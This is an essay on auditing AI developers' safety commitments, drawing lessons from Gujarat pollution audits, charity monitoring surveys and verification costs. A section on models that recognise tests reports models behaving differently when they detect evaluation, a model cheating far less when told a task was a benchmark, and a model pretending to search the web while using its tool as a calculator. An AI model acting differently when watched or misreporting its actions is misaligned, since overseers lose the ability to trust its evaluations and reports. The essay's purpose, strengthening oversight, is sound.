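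Vague commitments are a bigger problem. Anthropic once wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, which it could satisfy whether or not it consulted anyone. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing such clauses with if-then commitments that state what would trigger a consultation. Reviewers could also turn a framework into a list of specific controls and check whether each is in place.

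Until companies do this, an auditor can sort commitments into three groups, which are kept, broken, and too vague to judge. Two auditors should sort them separately, as Wang's team did with the White House commitments. The share that is too vague to judge would also be worth publishing, because otherwise a company could improve its compliance rate by writing promises that nobody can check.

The comparison with vaccination surveys is weakest for rare failures that could do enormous harm. A vaccination survey estimates an average, which is useful because each missed child adds a little to the total risk. The theft of a dangerous model might happen only once, and no sample of past cases could rule it out.

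An auditor can instead sample the ordinary failures that might lead to such an event, like missing approvals or unanswered security alarms. If staff ignored five of 100 randomly chosen alarms, the true share is probably between 2% and 11%, and the company has a problem worth fixing before a serious alarm arrives. Calculating the chance of a catastrophe from such figures is risky, because one jailbreak or one careless team might defeat several safeguards at once. Three safeguards that each fail 1% of the time would all fail together once in a million cases only if their failures were independent.

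AI systems also change quickly, whereas a vaccinated child remains vaccinated. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes to a system's tools, filters or settings after an audit.

One response is to sample moments in time. The auditor could draw 30 random times in the year and compare the configuration in use at each with the latest one the company had tested. If the company ran an untested configuration 10% of the time, the auditor would have about a 96% chance of catching it at least once. This works only if the company can't alter its records afterward, so it would have to send the auditor a fingerprint of each configuration as it goes live, much as nuclear fuel plants commit their data to an electronic mailbox.

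Some records may also become less informative. Even a complete log is less useful if the reasoning in it no longer explains what the model did. Developers commonly use one model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

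### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a child's vaccination status, an AI model's behaviour may change if the model recognises a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked them to identify the tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports a finding by Neo Research, a Singapore safety lab, that several Chinese models can also recognise safety tests and change their responses.

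Li's team measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they act on that recognition. Some evidence suggests that they do. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts a model to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative and says they come from a couple of days' work.

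Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found this in all six models it studied, comparing how they responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but naming an objective for the test moved success rates substantially, in one direction when the objective was correct and in the other when it was wrong. This may be compatible with the Fable result, because peralice's extra line mentioned agent behaviour, which revealed part of the objective.

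Test scores can therefore be too good or too bad, and auditors have no standard correction. Developers could help by publishing how much awareness of being tested changes each model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) writes that Anthropic reported signs that this awareness had shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

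The most promising option is to sample a new model's replies to real users' messages, as well as its responses to artificial tests. Williams's team took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Models suspected they were being tested about as rarely as in real use. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparisons, while OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts did so in seven.

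The method's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It concerned a fault in which the model uses its search tool as a calculator while pretending to search the web. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to imperfect imitation of the real environment. They still want stress tests for rare dangers, which may never occur in a sample of ordinary conversations. OpenAI staff both designed the method and judged its results, so it would be worth having outsiders repeat the work.

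If a model recognizes that it is being tested, that can distort an audit's measurements of the model, but it can't change whether the company ran the tests it promised or told the truth about the scores.

### Compliance without safety

Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough. The two can reach opposite conclusions. If one company promises a single weak test and runs it, while another promises ten strong tests and runs nine, only the first has complied, though the second company's model may be much safer.

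Auditors should therefore report the two conclusions separately, because a single grade could give the public false confidence in a weak framework.

Vaccination surveys have a milder version of this problem. An interviewer can establish that a child had three doses but not that the child is immune. Coverage is still a useful measure of protection because trials and decades of disease records show that the vaccines work. Nobody has comparable evidence that following an AI safety framework prevents a catastrophe, so a 95% compliance rate is much harder to translate into lives protected than 95% vaccination coverage.

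## Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Auditors probably report more honestly if the audited party neither chooses nor pays them and someone else checks a sample of their work. The best evidence is a field experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India. It made all these changes at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with AI developers, whose auditors would depend on them for access as well as money.

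### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly outside audits for factories with high pollution potential. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The factory chose and paid the auditor.

The scheme's safeguards required audit teams to renew their certification every two years, barred firms from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors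 were therefore probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The researchers hired engineering colleges to back-check the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places. For airborne particles, auditors working under the usual system reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, and 7% above it. In the back-checks, 19% of factories were in that range and 59% were over the limit.

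A single result just under a limit, such as xAI's 49% on its dishonesty test, may be chance, but a cluster like this needs an explanation. The back-checks did not cluster under the limit, which rules out two innocent explanations, that factories cut pollution only as far as the law requires and that the regulator set the limit at a level most factories could just meet. Either would have made the back-checks cluster there too. The back-checks also found more very clean factories than the auditors did, perhaps because it was cheaper for auditors to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure.

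Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Factories may have caused part of this, because they knew the audit date and could run their filters that day, whereas the back-checks came without warning. But advance notice doesn't explain why auditors charged less than the cost of measuring.

### What the experiment changed

Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator to randomly assign about half of the 473 factories to a new system for 2009 and 2010. The rest kept hiring their own auditors.

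Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor, whom it had to accept. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of an audit and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually about ten days after the audit. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

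Even if each reading has only a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who cheats often is likely to have a false reading checked. If each check is an independent draw, someone who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of a back-check on at least one of them.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 23 percentage points, or 80%, but did not end them. For airborne particles, auditors still put 39% of factories in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

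In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied. Any tendency for better auditors to join the new system therefore doesn't explain the result.

Factories also polluted less under the new system. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest factories. For one measure of organic waste in water, at factories whose waste water received no further treatment, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre (one standard deviation was 203). The average reading there was 191 and the limit was 30, so a typical factory could have made that cut and still been far over the limit.

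The factories had good reason to care what the auditors reported. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off utilities to about one in ten of them at least once, and it kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. An honest audit of an AI developer would probably change less if no regulator, insurer or customer acted on the findings.

### Which change mattered most?

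Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each change separately. They also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. A factory could still offer a better-paid auditor a bribe if nobody checked the readings. Back-checks would be a weak deterrent if factories still chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would keep getting hired. An auditor assigned at random might still skip the measurements if the fee didn't cover them.

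Some evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy had a separate effect. During the first year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system gradually fell, probably because factories were cleaning up. When the bonuses began at the start of the second year, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not introduce the bonuses at random. They had also just shown auditors how their first-year readings scored on the accuracy formula, which might have made them more careful even without a bonus.

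The experiment also nearly doubled what auditors earned per audit, so part of the improvement may have come from paying them enough to do the work. A regulator that chose the auditors but set a low fee might therefore see less improvement.

### Did the reform last?

The regulator approved changes to its scheme in 2012 and issued a revised version in January 2015, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study. J-PAL's press release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* describes the changes as some of those tested, and lists random assignment and double-checking. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* also lists a predetermined fee. Neither mentions pay for accuracy among the changes. The economists belong to J-PAL, a research network, so both organisations have an interest in showing that the study influenced policy. No published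 study appears to have measured whether Gujarat's auditors were still reporting honestly years later, or whether pollution stayed lower.

India has since copied part of the idea nationally. Its Environment Audit Rules of August 2025 assign auditors at random and bar them from auditing projects in which they have financial, professional or family ties, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But the rules don't specify who pays. They state only that fees "shall be subject to any guidelines issued by the Central Government", according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025).

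If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails, according to LiveLaw's *Green Audits*. The government can therefore correct an auditor who is too lenient, but the same rule lets a lenient official overrule an honest auditor, though the official must record the reasons and get a senior officer's approval.

### Independent surveys of health charities

Charities face a similar conflict of interest when they measure their own results. Evidence Action runs chlorine dispensers at rural water points in Africa, and its staff used to test whether households had chlorinated their drinking water. In 2024, new data from Kenya suggested that fewer people used the dispensers than the charity's monitoring had shown. However, GiveWell, a charity evaluator and one of Evidence Action's funders, warned in its *Lookback* that the two sources were hard to compare directly.

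GiveWell then commissioned an independent survey in Uganda and Malawi. Evidence Action's *Following the evidence, even when it's hard* reports that the survey found about 70% fewer people with detectable chlorine in their water than the charity's monitoring had indicated. GiveWell's *Following the Data on Dispensers for Safe Water* estimates roughly 2 million users instead of 5 million, or about 60% fewer.

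A gap of this size can arise without anyone lying. The volunteers who maintained the dispensers and encouraged people to use them also listed the households for the survey, and the sample over-represented known users. Staff then measured chlorine by matching the water to a colour wheel, which requires some judgement.

Evidence Action's supervisors did a form of back-check by phoning 5–10% of the surveyed households. The calls confirmed that staff had followed the procedure, but the supervisors worked for the same organisation and called people from the same skewed sample. A back-check therefore has to be independent of both the original sample and the original interviewer. To its credit, the charity published the finding and is closing all its dispensers in Malawi and almost half of those in Uganda.

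An outside survey firm may not be independent enough if the charity hires it. GiveWell (2026) looked back at a programme that gives iron and folic acid tablets to schoolchildren in India. Surveys commissioned by Evidence Action, which supported the programme, showed coverage rising by 34 percentage points, while government data showed a rise of 17. It isn't clear which is right, and the government isn't a neutral source either. GiveWell plans to consider hiring survey firms itself, as it has already done for a water programme in India.

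Independent interviewers can also cut corners. When GiveWell's researchers accompanied survey teams in Uganda and Nigeria, they saw long days and time pressure that made it tempting to skip households that were hard to reach. GiveWell has since drafted guidelines that include tracking interviewers by GPS and checking a random sample of households to confirm that they took part.

The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which buys mosquito nets for large campaigns, has long had a second team revisit 5% of households. GiveWell's *Scope of Work*, a plan for reviewing the charity's monitoring, describes two weaknesses in these checks. The team selects the households in the field, so it can pick convenient ones. AMF could also match only about 10% of the revisits to the original records by exact name, or 30–40% with looser matching, so most revisits could not reveal a false record. At one point a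 partner in Malawi entered the data from its revisits into a computer but never compared them with the original survey, according to GiveWell's *Trip Report*.

AMF found it impractical to change the revisits but agreed to add a survey of centrally chosen random households straight after each distribution. The sample comes from the distribution list, so it misses families left off it. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* describes two further checks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A local firm visits a sample of surveyed households, and an independent monitor watches net distributions in 40 villages per province and does back-checks in 10. AMF still hires both, so they are more independent of the people who hand out the nets than of AMF.

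### Who could pay for AI audits?

Organisations that assess AI models get their money from a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for developers' contracts may become rubber stamps, which they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. A developer can agree to pay the same fee whatever the auditor finds, but the auditor may still hope for another contract next year.

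In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's yearly fees can count as a threat to the firm's independence. A firm that audits only the most advanced AI would struggle to keep every client below that level, because even five clients of equal size would each provide 20% of its fees.

The arrangement closest to Gujarat's is a pooled fund. Developers would pay a levy, and a regulator or independent body would use it to hire the auditors. No company could then withhold payment from a critical auditor. But if developers controlled the body running the fund, it could favour lenient auditors just as a single developer could.

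Insurers could also pay. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, so it has a reason to want the truth, and Brundage and colleagues call insurers natural clients for auditors. However, an insurer cares mainly about losses it would have to cover. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer has little financial reason to investigate whether an accident would cost $10 billion or $100 billion. Two of the proposal's authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which might benefit if insurers took on this role.

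The proposal recommends none of these models because there is little evidence about how well they work. It calls for urgent research and for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

Illinois's law lets the developer choose its auditor. A regulator could assign auditors at random instead, but it would have far fewer candidates than in Gujarat, where at least 34 firms took part each year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of advanced AI at specialised nonprofits and government institutes. If three firms could assess biological risks and one had just advised the developer, the regulator would have two to choose from, but a random draw would still stop the developer from choosing the more lenient one. The regulator could also pick only the lead auditor at random and let that firm bring in specialists.

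### Checking the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. Congress created that board after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The AI version would set standards, hold auditors accountable and withdraw accreditation from bad ones.

Gujarat's regulator could already strike off dishonest auditors, but its review of their reports was mostly a formality. A supervisor needs its own evidence to check auditors' reports against. For AI audits, a second team could rerun a random share of the auditor's tests and reread some of the same logs. The developer would have to keep the exact model version the auditor tested, because a newer one might give different results.

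Paying AI auditors for accuracy would be harder, because a second team can't remeasure a judgement the way it can a pollution reading. Bonuses could reward accuracy on facts such as test dates and scores, but auditors might then focus on those facts and neglect the harder judgements.

### Access and future jobs

A pooled fund doesn't make an auditor fully independent, because the developer still controls access to its models and records. An evaluator who wants to see the next model has a reason to soften criticism of the current one. Developers can also obstruct an assessment without refusing access. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators have faced severe limits on how many requests they could send, and updates during testing that made earlier results useless. Evaluators often get only days to do their work, and rarely more than a few weeks. These problems may be accidental, but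 they make it easier to miss a danger.

Standard contracts could set the auditor's access and time in advance. If a company withholds something without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. Companies would then gain less by hiding bad results.

Auditors may also hope to work for a developer, or may have come from one and still own its shares. Other industries impose cooling-off periods on people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. In AI, a long cooling-off period could exclude many of the few qualified people. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and that recent employees could do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. The rule on shares could be hard to follow, because former staff of a private company can't always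 sell at short notice.

The Gujarat result is mildly encouraging because the same audit firms became more honest when their incentives changed. But the experiment didn't test what happens when an auditor hopes for a job at the factory.

### The case for letting developers pay

Developer-paid audits have practical advantages. A company can hire an auditor as soon as a model is ready, while a public fund might first need a law, a budget and a tendering process. The company also knows its systems, so it can look for the right specialists, whereas governments may lack the expertise to judge who is qualified.

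Secrecy is probably the hardest objection to random assignment. A developer may show more to a firm it trusts than to an unfamiliar one that also works for a competitor. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that shared auditors could carry information from one company to another. But companies already give financial auditors and security testers access to sensitive records under strict contracts.

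These reasons support involving developers more strongly than they support letting them pick and dismiss their auditors. A regulator could keep a list of auditors approved for expertise and security, then assign one to each developer for several years at a fixed fee. The developer could object to an auditor by showing a conflict of interest, such as current work for a rival. A long appointment would save time at each release, but the auditor might grow too friendly with the company, which makes back-checks more important.

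Setting this up could take years, and a developer-paid audit may be better than none in the meantime. Its readers should at least be able to see who chose the auditor, who could cancel the contract and who had to approve the published text.

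## What does checking cost, and how much is worth paying for?

Verification in health programmes has cost from 1% of spending to 50 cents per dollar paid out in rewards, and some of the most expensive checks produced results that nobody used. For AI developers, delaying a release for an audit could cost far more than the auditors' fee. A check is worth paying for if its result could change a decision, or if the prospect of being checked discourages false reports.

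### The price of a household survey

Nigeria's 2018 Demographic and Health Survey cost about $13 million, according to GiveWell. Interviewers questioned around 55,000 people, so each interview cost roughly $240. They had to drive to villages across the country and spend a couple of hours with each person. Because of the expense, most countries in the programme run a survey only about once every five years.

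Many national surveys are cheaper. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data (2018) puts the cost of a World Bank survey of living standards at about $1.7 million. *Costing Household Surveys for Monitoring Progress Toward Ending Extreme Poverty* estimates that 390 surveys in 78 countries would cost $945 million, or about $2.4 million each, including technical help for national statistics offices.

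A check on a single question can cost far less. The budget for checking mosquito nets in one district of Malawi was $12,849, according to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2015). Phone surveys are even cheaper, but the interviewer can't inspect a net or a vaccination card.

Budgets often determine sample size. Gavi's auditors, for example, visited only as many clinics as two teams could reach in two weeks.

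### Relying on one funder

The US government paid for most of the Demographic and Health Surveys for 40 years. In early 2025 it cancelled a five-year contract worth $236.8 million, which halted more than two dozen surveys (Jerving 2026, *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*). The surveys were independent of the governments whose figures they tested, but they still depended on US funding.

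The Gates Foundation provided $39 million over three years, or about $13 million a year, compared with $47 million under the US contract. By May 2026, 15 surveys were under way, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026). But the Gates grant ends in 2028, and the foundation has had limited success in attracting other donors, so the programme still depends on one dominant funder. Countries that had never relied on US money continued their surveys without interruption.

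In the UN's 2024 population estimates, these surveys supplied 57% of the data on child deaths in the least developed countries. Losing them would also weaken the check on governments' vaccination figures.

A fund for AI audits could collapse in the same way if one government or philanthropist supplied most of the money. Several funders with staggered, multi-year commitments would make that less likely. The auditors' records should also be stored in more than one place. In 2026 the company that runs the health surveys began looking for partners to host copies of its archive because it recognised the danger of relying on a single location.

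### What extra precision costs

Halving the margin of error takes four times the sample. Suppose a survey has fixed costs of $50,000 for planning and training, and each interview costs another $100. For a simple random sample and true coverage near 50%, the costs would be:

| Margin of error | Interviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 | $59,700 |
| ±5 points | 385 | $88,500 |
| ±2.5 points | 1,537 | $203,700 |
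| ±1.25 points | 6,147 | $664,700 |

The first halving of the margin of error adds about $29,000 to the cost, and the last adds about $461,000. Whether the extra precision is worth the money depends on the decision it would inform. In Ethiopia in 2015, even a survey with a ten-point margin would have shown the gap between official and survey coverage. A donor deciding whether coverage is above 80% may need much more precision if the true figure is 78%.

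AMF, the mosquito-net charity, tested whether less data would be enough. For many years it sent interviewers every six months to 5% of the households that had received nets. In an 18-month trial in Uganda, it randomly divided 124 health sub-districts into five groups. In four of the groups, interviewers visited either 5% or 1.5% of households every six or nine months. The fifth group, a control, had one survey at 18 months.

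AMF concluded that visiting 1.5% of households every nine months cost less and produced data that was no less valuable, so it adopted that schedule. In an area with 100,000 households, this cuts visits over 18 months from 15,000 to 3,000. The margin of error for each round widens from about 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points, before any allowance for clustering, which matters little for finding out whether 60% or 80% of families still use their nets. The saving could be large, since AMF's surveys had covered 2.4 million households by July 2025, according to Giving What We Can's *A spotlight on Against Malaria Foundation's Post-Distribution Survey (PDM) process* (2025).

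AMF drew this conclusion itself, and it concerns how well the surveys track the use of nets. It may not apply to checks meant to deter dishonesty, because people may behave differently if they expect fewer visits. The smaller sample also gives much less detail about individual places, since 1.5% of a village of 200 households is only three households.

### Half a dollar of checking for each dollar of rewards

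In performance-based financing, a government or donor pays clinics for each service they report, such as $5 for a delivery. Clinics can earn more by reporting services they never provided, so these programmes spend a good deal on verification.

In the year to June 2014, a pilot programme in Benin paid clinics and hospitals $1,936,075 in rewards and spent $958,484 on verification, or about 50 cents per dollar of rewards (Antony, Bertone and Barthes 2017, *Exploring implementation practices in results-based financing*). *Using supervised learning to select audit targets in performance-based financing in health* (Grover, Bauhoff and Friedman 2019) gives a lower figure for Benin, about 30 cents. It also puts the cost of verification in Burundi at 1% of spending, while Antony and colleagues cite a study that found 16%.

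These figures may not be directly comparable, because the lower ones probably cover only the final outside check and the higher ones all verification. In Benin, 61% of the verification money went to community organisations that traced patients to confirm their treatment, which works out at 30 cents per dollar of rewards.

Benin got little for this money. Hardly anyone analysed the results of the patient interviews, and officials rarely penalised clinics for over-reporting. The community organisations were also supposed to make unannounced visits to clinics but never did. Verification contributed to payment delays, and some payments reached clinics eight months after the end of the quarter they covered. The programme eventually suspended the patient interviews while it designed a better procedure. Antony and colleagues had worked for the agency that carried out much of the verification, so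 they had little reason to exaggerate its faults.

Another programme in Benin had health workers review each other's results. In 2016 it spent €106,714 on these reviews and €28,965 on checks by patients' groups, according to *Performance-Based Financing to Strengthen the Health System in Benin*. That is about 8 euro cents per inhabitant, compared with about 40 US cents in the other programme, though the two budgets may not cover the same tasks. Peer review is less independent, because colleagues who expect to swap roles have a reason to be lenient.

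### Checking where the risk is highest

Grover's team used 2013 data from 140 clinics in Zambia to test how much risk-based selection could save. Between 15% and 23% of the clinics substantially over-reported in any one quarter, so a random sample would find over-reporting at about that rate. Choosing clinics that had over-reported in the previous quarter raised the rate to between 39% and 45%.

A machine-learning model did much better, with 77% to 89% accuracy in later quarters. The researchers calculate that it could cut the net cost of checking a clinic from $2,039 to $728. All of that saving comes from collecting more fines, since the visit itself costs the same. The accuracy may also be overstated, because the model's inputs included the verified figures as well as the reported ones. If the verified figures came from the quarter being predicted, the model used data that auditors could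 get only by visiting the clinic first.

The simpler rule of returning to previous offenders doesn't have this problem. Grover and colleagues suggest retraining the model from time to time on a new random sample to keep up with changes in clinics' behaviour.

Auditors can also use payment rules to decide where to look. A circumcision programme for HIV prevention in Zimbabwe paid more for patients aged 15 to 29. Gorman, Arce and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with overreporting based on community verification results*, found that interviewers were less likely to reach these patients. Those they reached were more than twice as likely as other patients to give answers that did not confirm the operation. The researchers suspect that staff may have invented some of the records.

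Interviewers never spoke to 45% of the 2,565 patients selected, and 19% of those they interviewed did not confirm the operation. If all the missing patients had the operation, about 10% of the selected records were unconfirmed. If none of them did, the figure was 55%. A programme that saves money by giving up quickly on missing patients may therefore fail to detect most of the fraud.

Repeated checks don't guarantee improvement. In Côte d'Ivoire, outside auditors checked earlier verification in 14 rounds, using both risk-based and random selection. *Counter-verification in performance-based financing* (Kiendrébéogo, Bediakon and colleagues, 2025) reports that service counts for primary clinics were off by more than 10% in ten of the 14 rounds, with no clear trend towards improvement. Poor record-keeping was a major cause, and many earlier recommendations had led to no action.

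There is little wider evidence on which approach gives the best value. Vergeer, Heard and colleagues note in *Verification in results-based financing for health* that there is little documentation of different verification strategies and their results.

### When does a false report pay?

Auditors can't check everything, so much of the value of an audit lies in deterrence. On average, a false report does not pay if:

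chance of detection × penalty > gain from the false report

If an audit has a 20% chance of detecting a false report and the fine is $1 million, California's maximum per violation, the expected penalty is $200,000. The audit then deters only companies that expect to gain less than that from a false report. If a company expected to gain $50 million, a $1 million fine would not deter it even if detection were certain. At a 20% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $250 million to deter that company.

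Other consequences can matter more than the fine. If exposure cost the company $20 million in lost business, and a regulator withheld permission to release its next model for 30 days at a cost of $5 million a day, the company would lose $170 million on top of the fine. Repeated audits also make detection more likely. If the company has to maintain the same false claim through five audits, each with an independent 20% chance of exposing it, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

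| Consequences of detection | Gains deterred by one audit | Gains deterred by five audits |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine | Up to $0.2 million | Up to $0.67 million |
| Fine and $20 million in lost business | Up to $4.2 million | Up to $14 million |
| Fine, lost business and a 30-day delay | Up to $34 million | Up to $115 million |

The amounts are invented, but they show why the power to delay a release could deter more than a large increase in the number of audits. Even raising the chance of detection from 20% to 100% would multiply the expected penalty by only five, while adding the delay to the fine and the lost business would multiply it by about eight.

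The formula assumes that detection leads to punishment, which in Benin it usually didn't. If a regulator imposed the $1 million fine in only one in ten cases it detected, the audit would deter violations worth up to $20,000 instead of $200,000.

It also assumes that auditors never accuse an honest company. If they wrongly accuse honest companies 5% of the time, those companies face an expected penalty too. Lying then adds only 15 percentage points to the risk of a penalty, which deters gains of up to $150,000. Harsh penalties for small discrepancies can also punish honest mistakes. A programme in Mozambique withheld all payment for a service if reported and verified figures differed by 10%, according to *The effect of a performance-based financing program on HIV and maternal/child health*. A clinic that treated ten patients could lose the whole payment by misplacing one record.

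The formula also doesn't distinguish a company from the people who run it. A manager might earn a bonus for an early launch and leave before the company pays the fine. Many false reports are also mistakes, like the arithmetic errors in Sierra Leone's clinics, and better forms or training may prevent more of these than a larger penalty would. Finally, the formula compares the penalty with the company's gain and leaves out the harm to everyone else. A false safety claim that earns a company $1 million could contribute to an accident that costs the public $1 billion.

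### What would an AI audit cost?

AI audits vary too much in scope to have a standard price, so the following estimates use assumed prices to show which costs are likely to matter. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Review of AMF’s Monitoring (March 2024)* (2024) provides one real price for outside expertise, a $94,500 grant for a ten-week review of the charity AMF's plans to improve its monitoring. Specialists in AI security or biological weapons probably charge more.

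At $10,000 per person per week, five auditors checking for eight weeks whether a developer had followed its safety framework would cost $400,000. Twenty people examining the whole company for six months would cost about $5.2 million. Computing might add much less. Rerunning 300 tests that each needed 100 chip-hours would cost $90,000 at $3 per chip-hour, though long tests of AI agents could cost many times more.

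Delay could be the largest cost. If a company postponed a release for the 20 business days in the EU code's example and lost $5 million per calendar day, the four-week delay would cost $140 million, or 27 times the fee for the six-month audit. This is close to a worst case, because customers can keep paying for the previous model. Outside evaluators can also work alongside the company's own testers. An annual audit of past conduct, such as the one Illinois will require, need not delay any release.

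The cost of exposing secrets is harder to estimate. If an audit had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a leak that cost the company $1 billion, the expected loss would be $1 million, but both the probability and the size of the loss are guesses.

A shortage of experts may limit audits more than a shortage of money. Auditing five developers for six months would occupy 100 of the few hundred full-time specialists outside the companies, and many of them would have to stop other safety work. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, including graduate students, to do some of the auditing. They warn that demanding more audits than the profession can deliver would encourage auditors to cut corners. They also note that auditors might refuse to examine the riskiest systems if a lawsuit could cost them far more than their fee, and propose carefully limited legal protection for auditors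 who follow good practice.

A fixed audit fee weighs most heavily on small developers. A $1 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in revenue 0.2% of that revenue, but it would cost a company with $10 million in revenue 10%. Exempting companies below a revenue threshold would avoid this problem, but it could also exempt a company that builds a powerful model before it sells anything. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence as a developer that does not prioritise releasing products. A better rule might consider the model's capability as well as the company's revenue, and use public money to cover part of the cost for small companies.

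From the public's point of view, a $1 million audit would be worth its price if it lowered the chance of a $1 billion accident by more than 0.1 percentage points. It is unclear whether audits would do that. Even if they did, a developer might buy too few, because it pays for the audit while other people would bear much of the damage from an accident.

### Three ways to spend $1 million

At $10,000 per person per week, $1 million buys 100 weeks of an auditor's time. A regulator could spend all of it on one deep audit a year, with ten people working for ten weeks. It could instead pay for 50 unannounced checks on random days, each taking two people one week. It could also split the money between a smaller deep audit, with six people working for ten weeks, and 20 random checks.

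| Problem | Deep audit | 50 random checks | Mixed programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard switched off for two weeks | Found only if records show it | 86% chance of detection | 54% chance from the random checks alone |
| Company tidies up before auditors arrive | Probably missed | Probably found | Fair chance of detection |
| Model or test runs missing from the company's lists | Good chance of detection | Probably missed | Fair chance of detection |
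| Weak reasoning behind a release decision | Good chance of detection | Probably missed | Good chance of detection |

The percentages assume that auditors choose each day independently and always notice when the safeguard is off. The other entries are judgements. In a week, two people can compare a live system with its latest tested version, but they could hardly account for a year's computing power or interview everyone involved in a disputed decision.

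The mixed programme is probably the best use of the money for a large developer. It has fewer random checks, but the deep audit makes them more useful by testing whether the lists they sample from are complete. If the auditors don't yet trust those lists, the regulator should spend more on the deep audit in the first year and move money to random checks as the records improve.

None of the three programmes is well suited to a sudden change, such as a major release the week after the deep audit ends. Brundage and colleagues recommend extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents. In the mixed programme, dropping five of the 20 random checks would free ten weeks of auditors' time for such reviews, but would lower the chance that a random check catches the two-week lapse from 54% to 44%.
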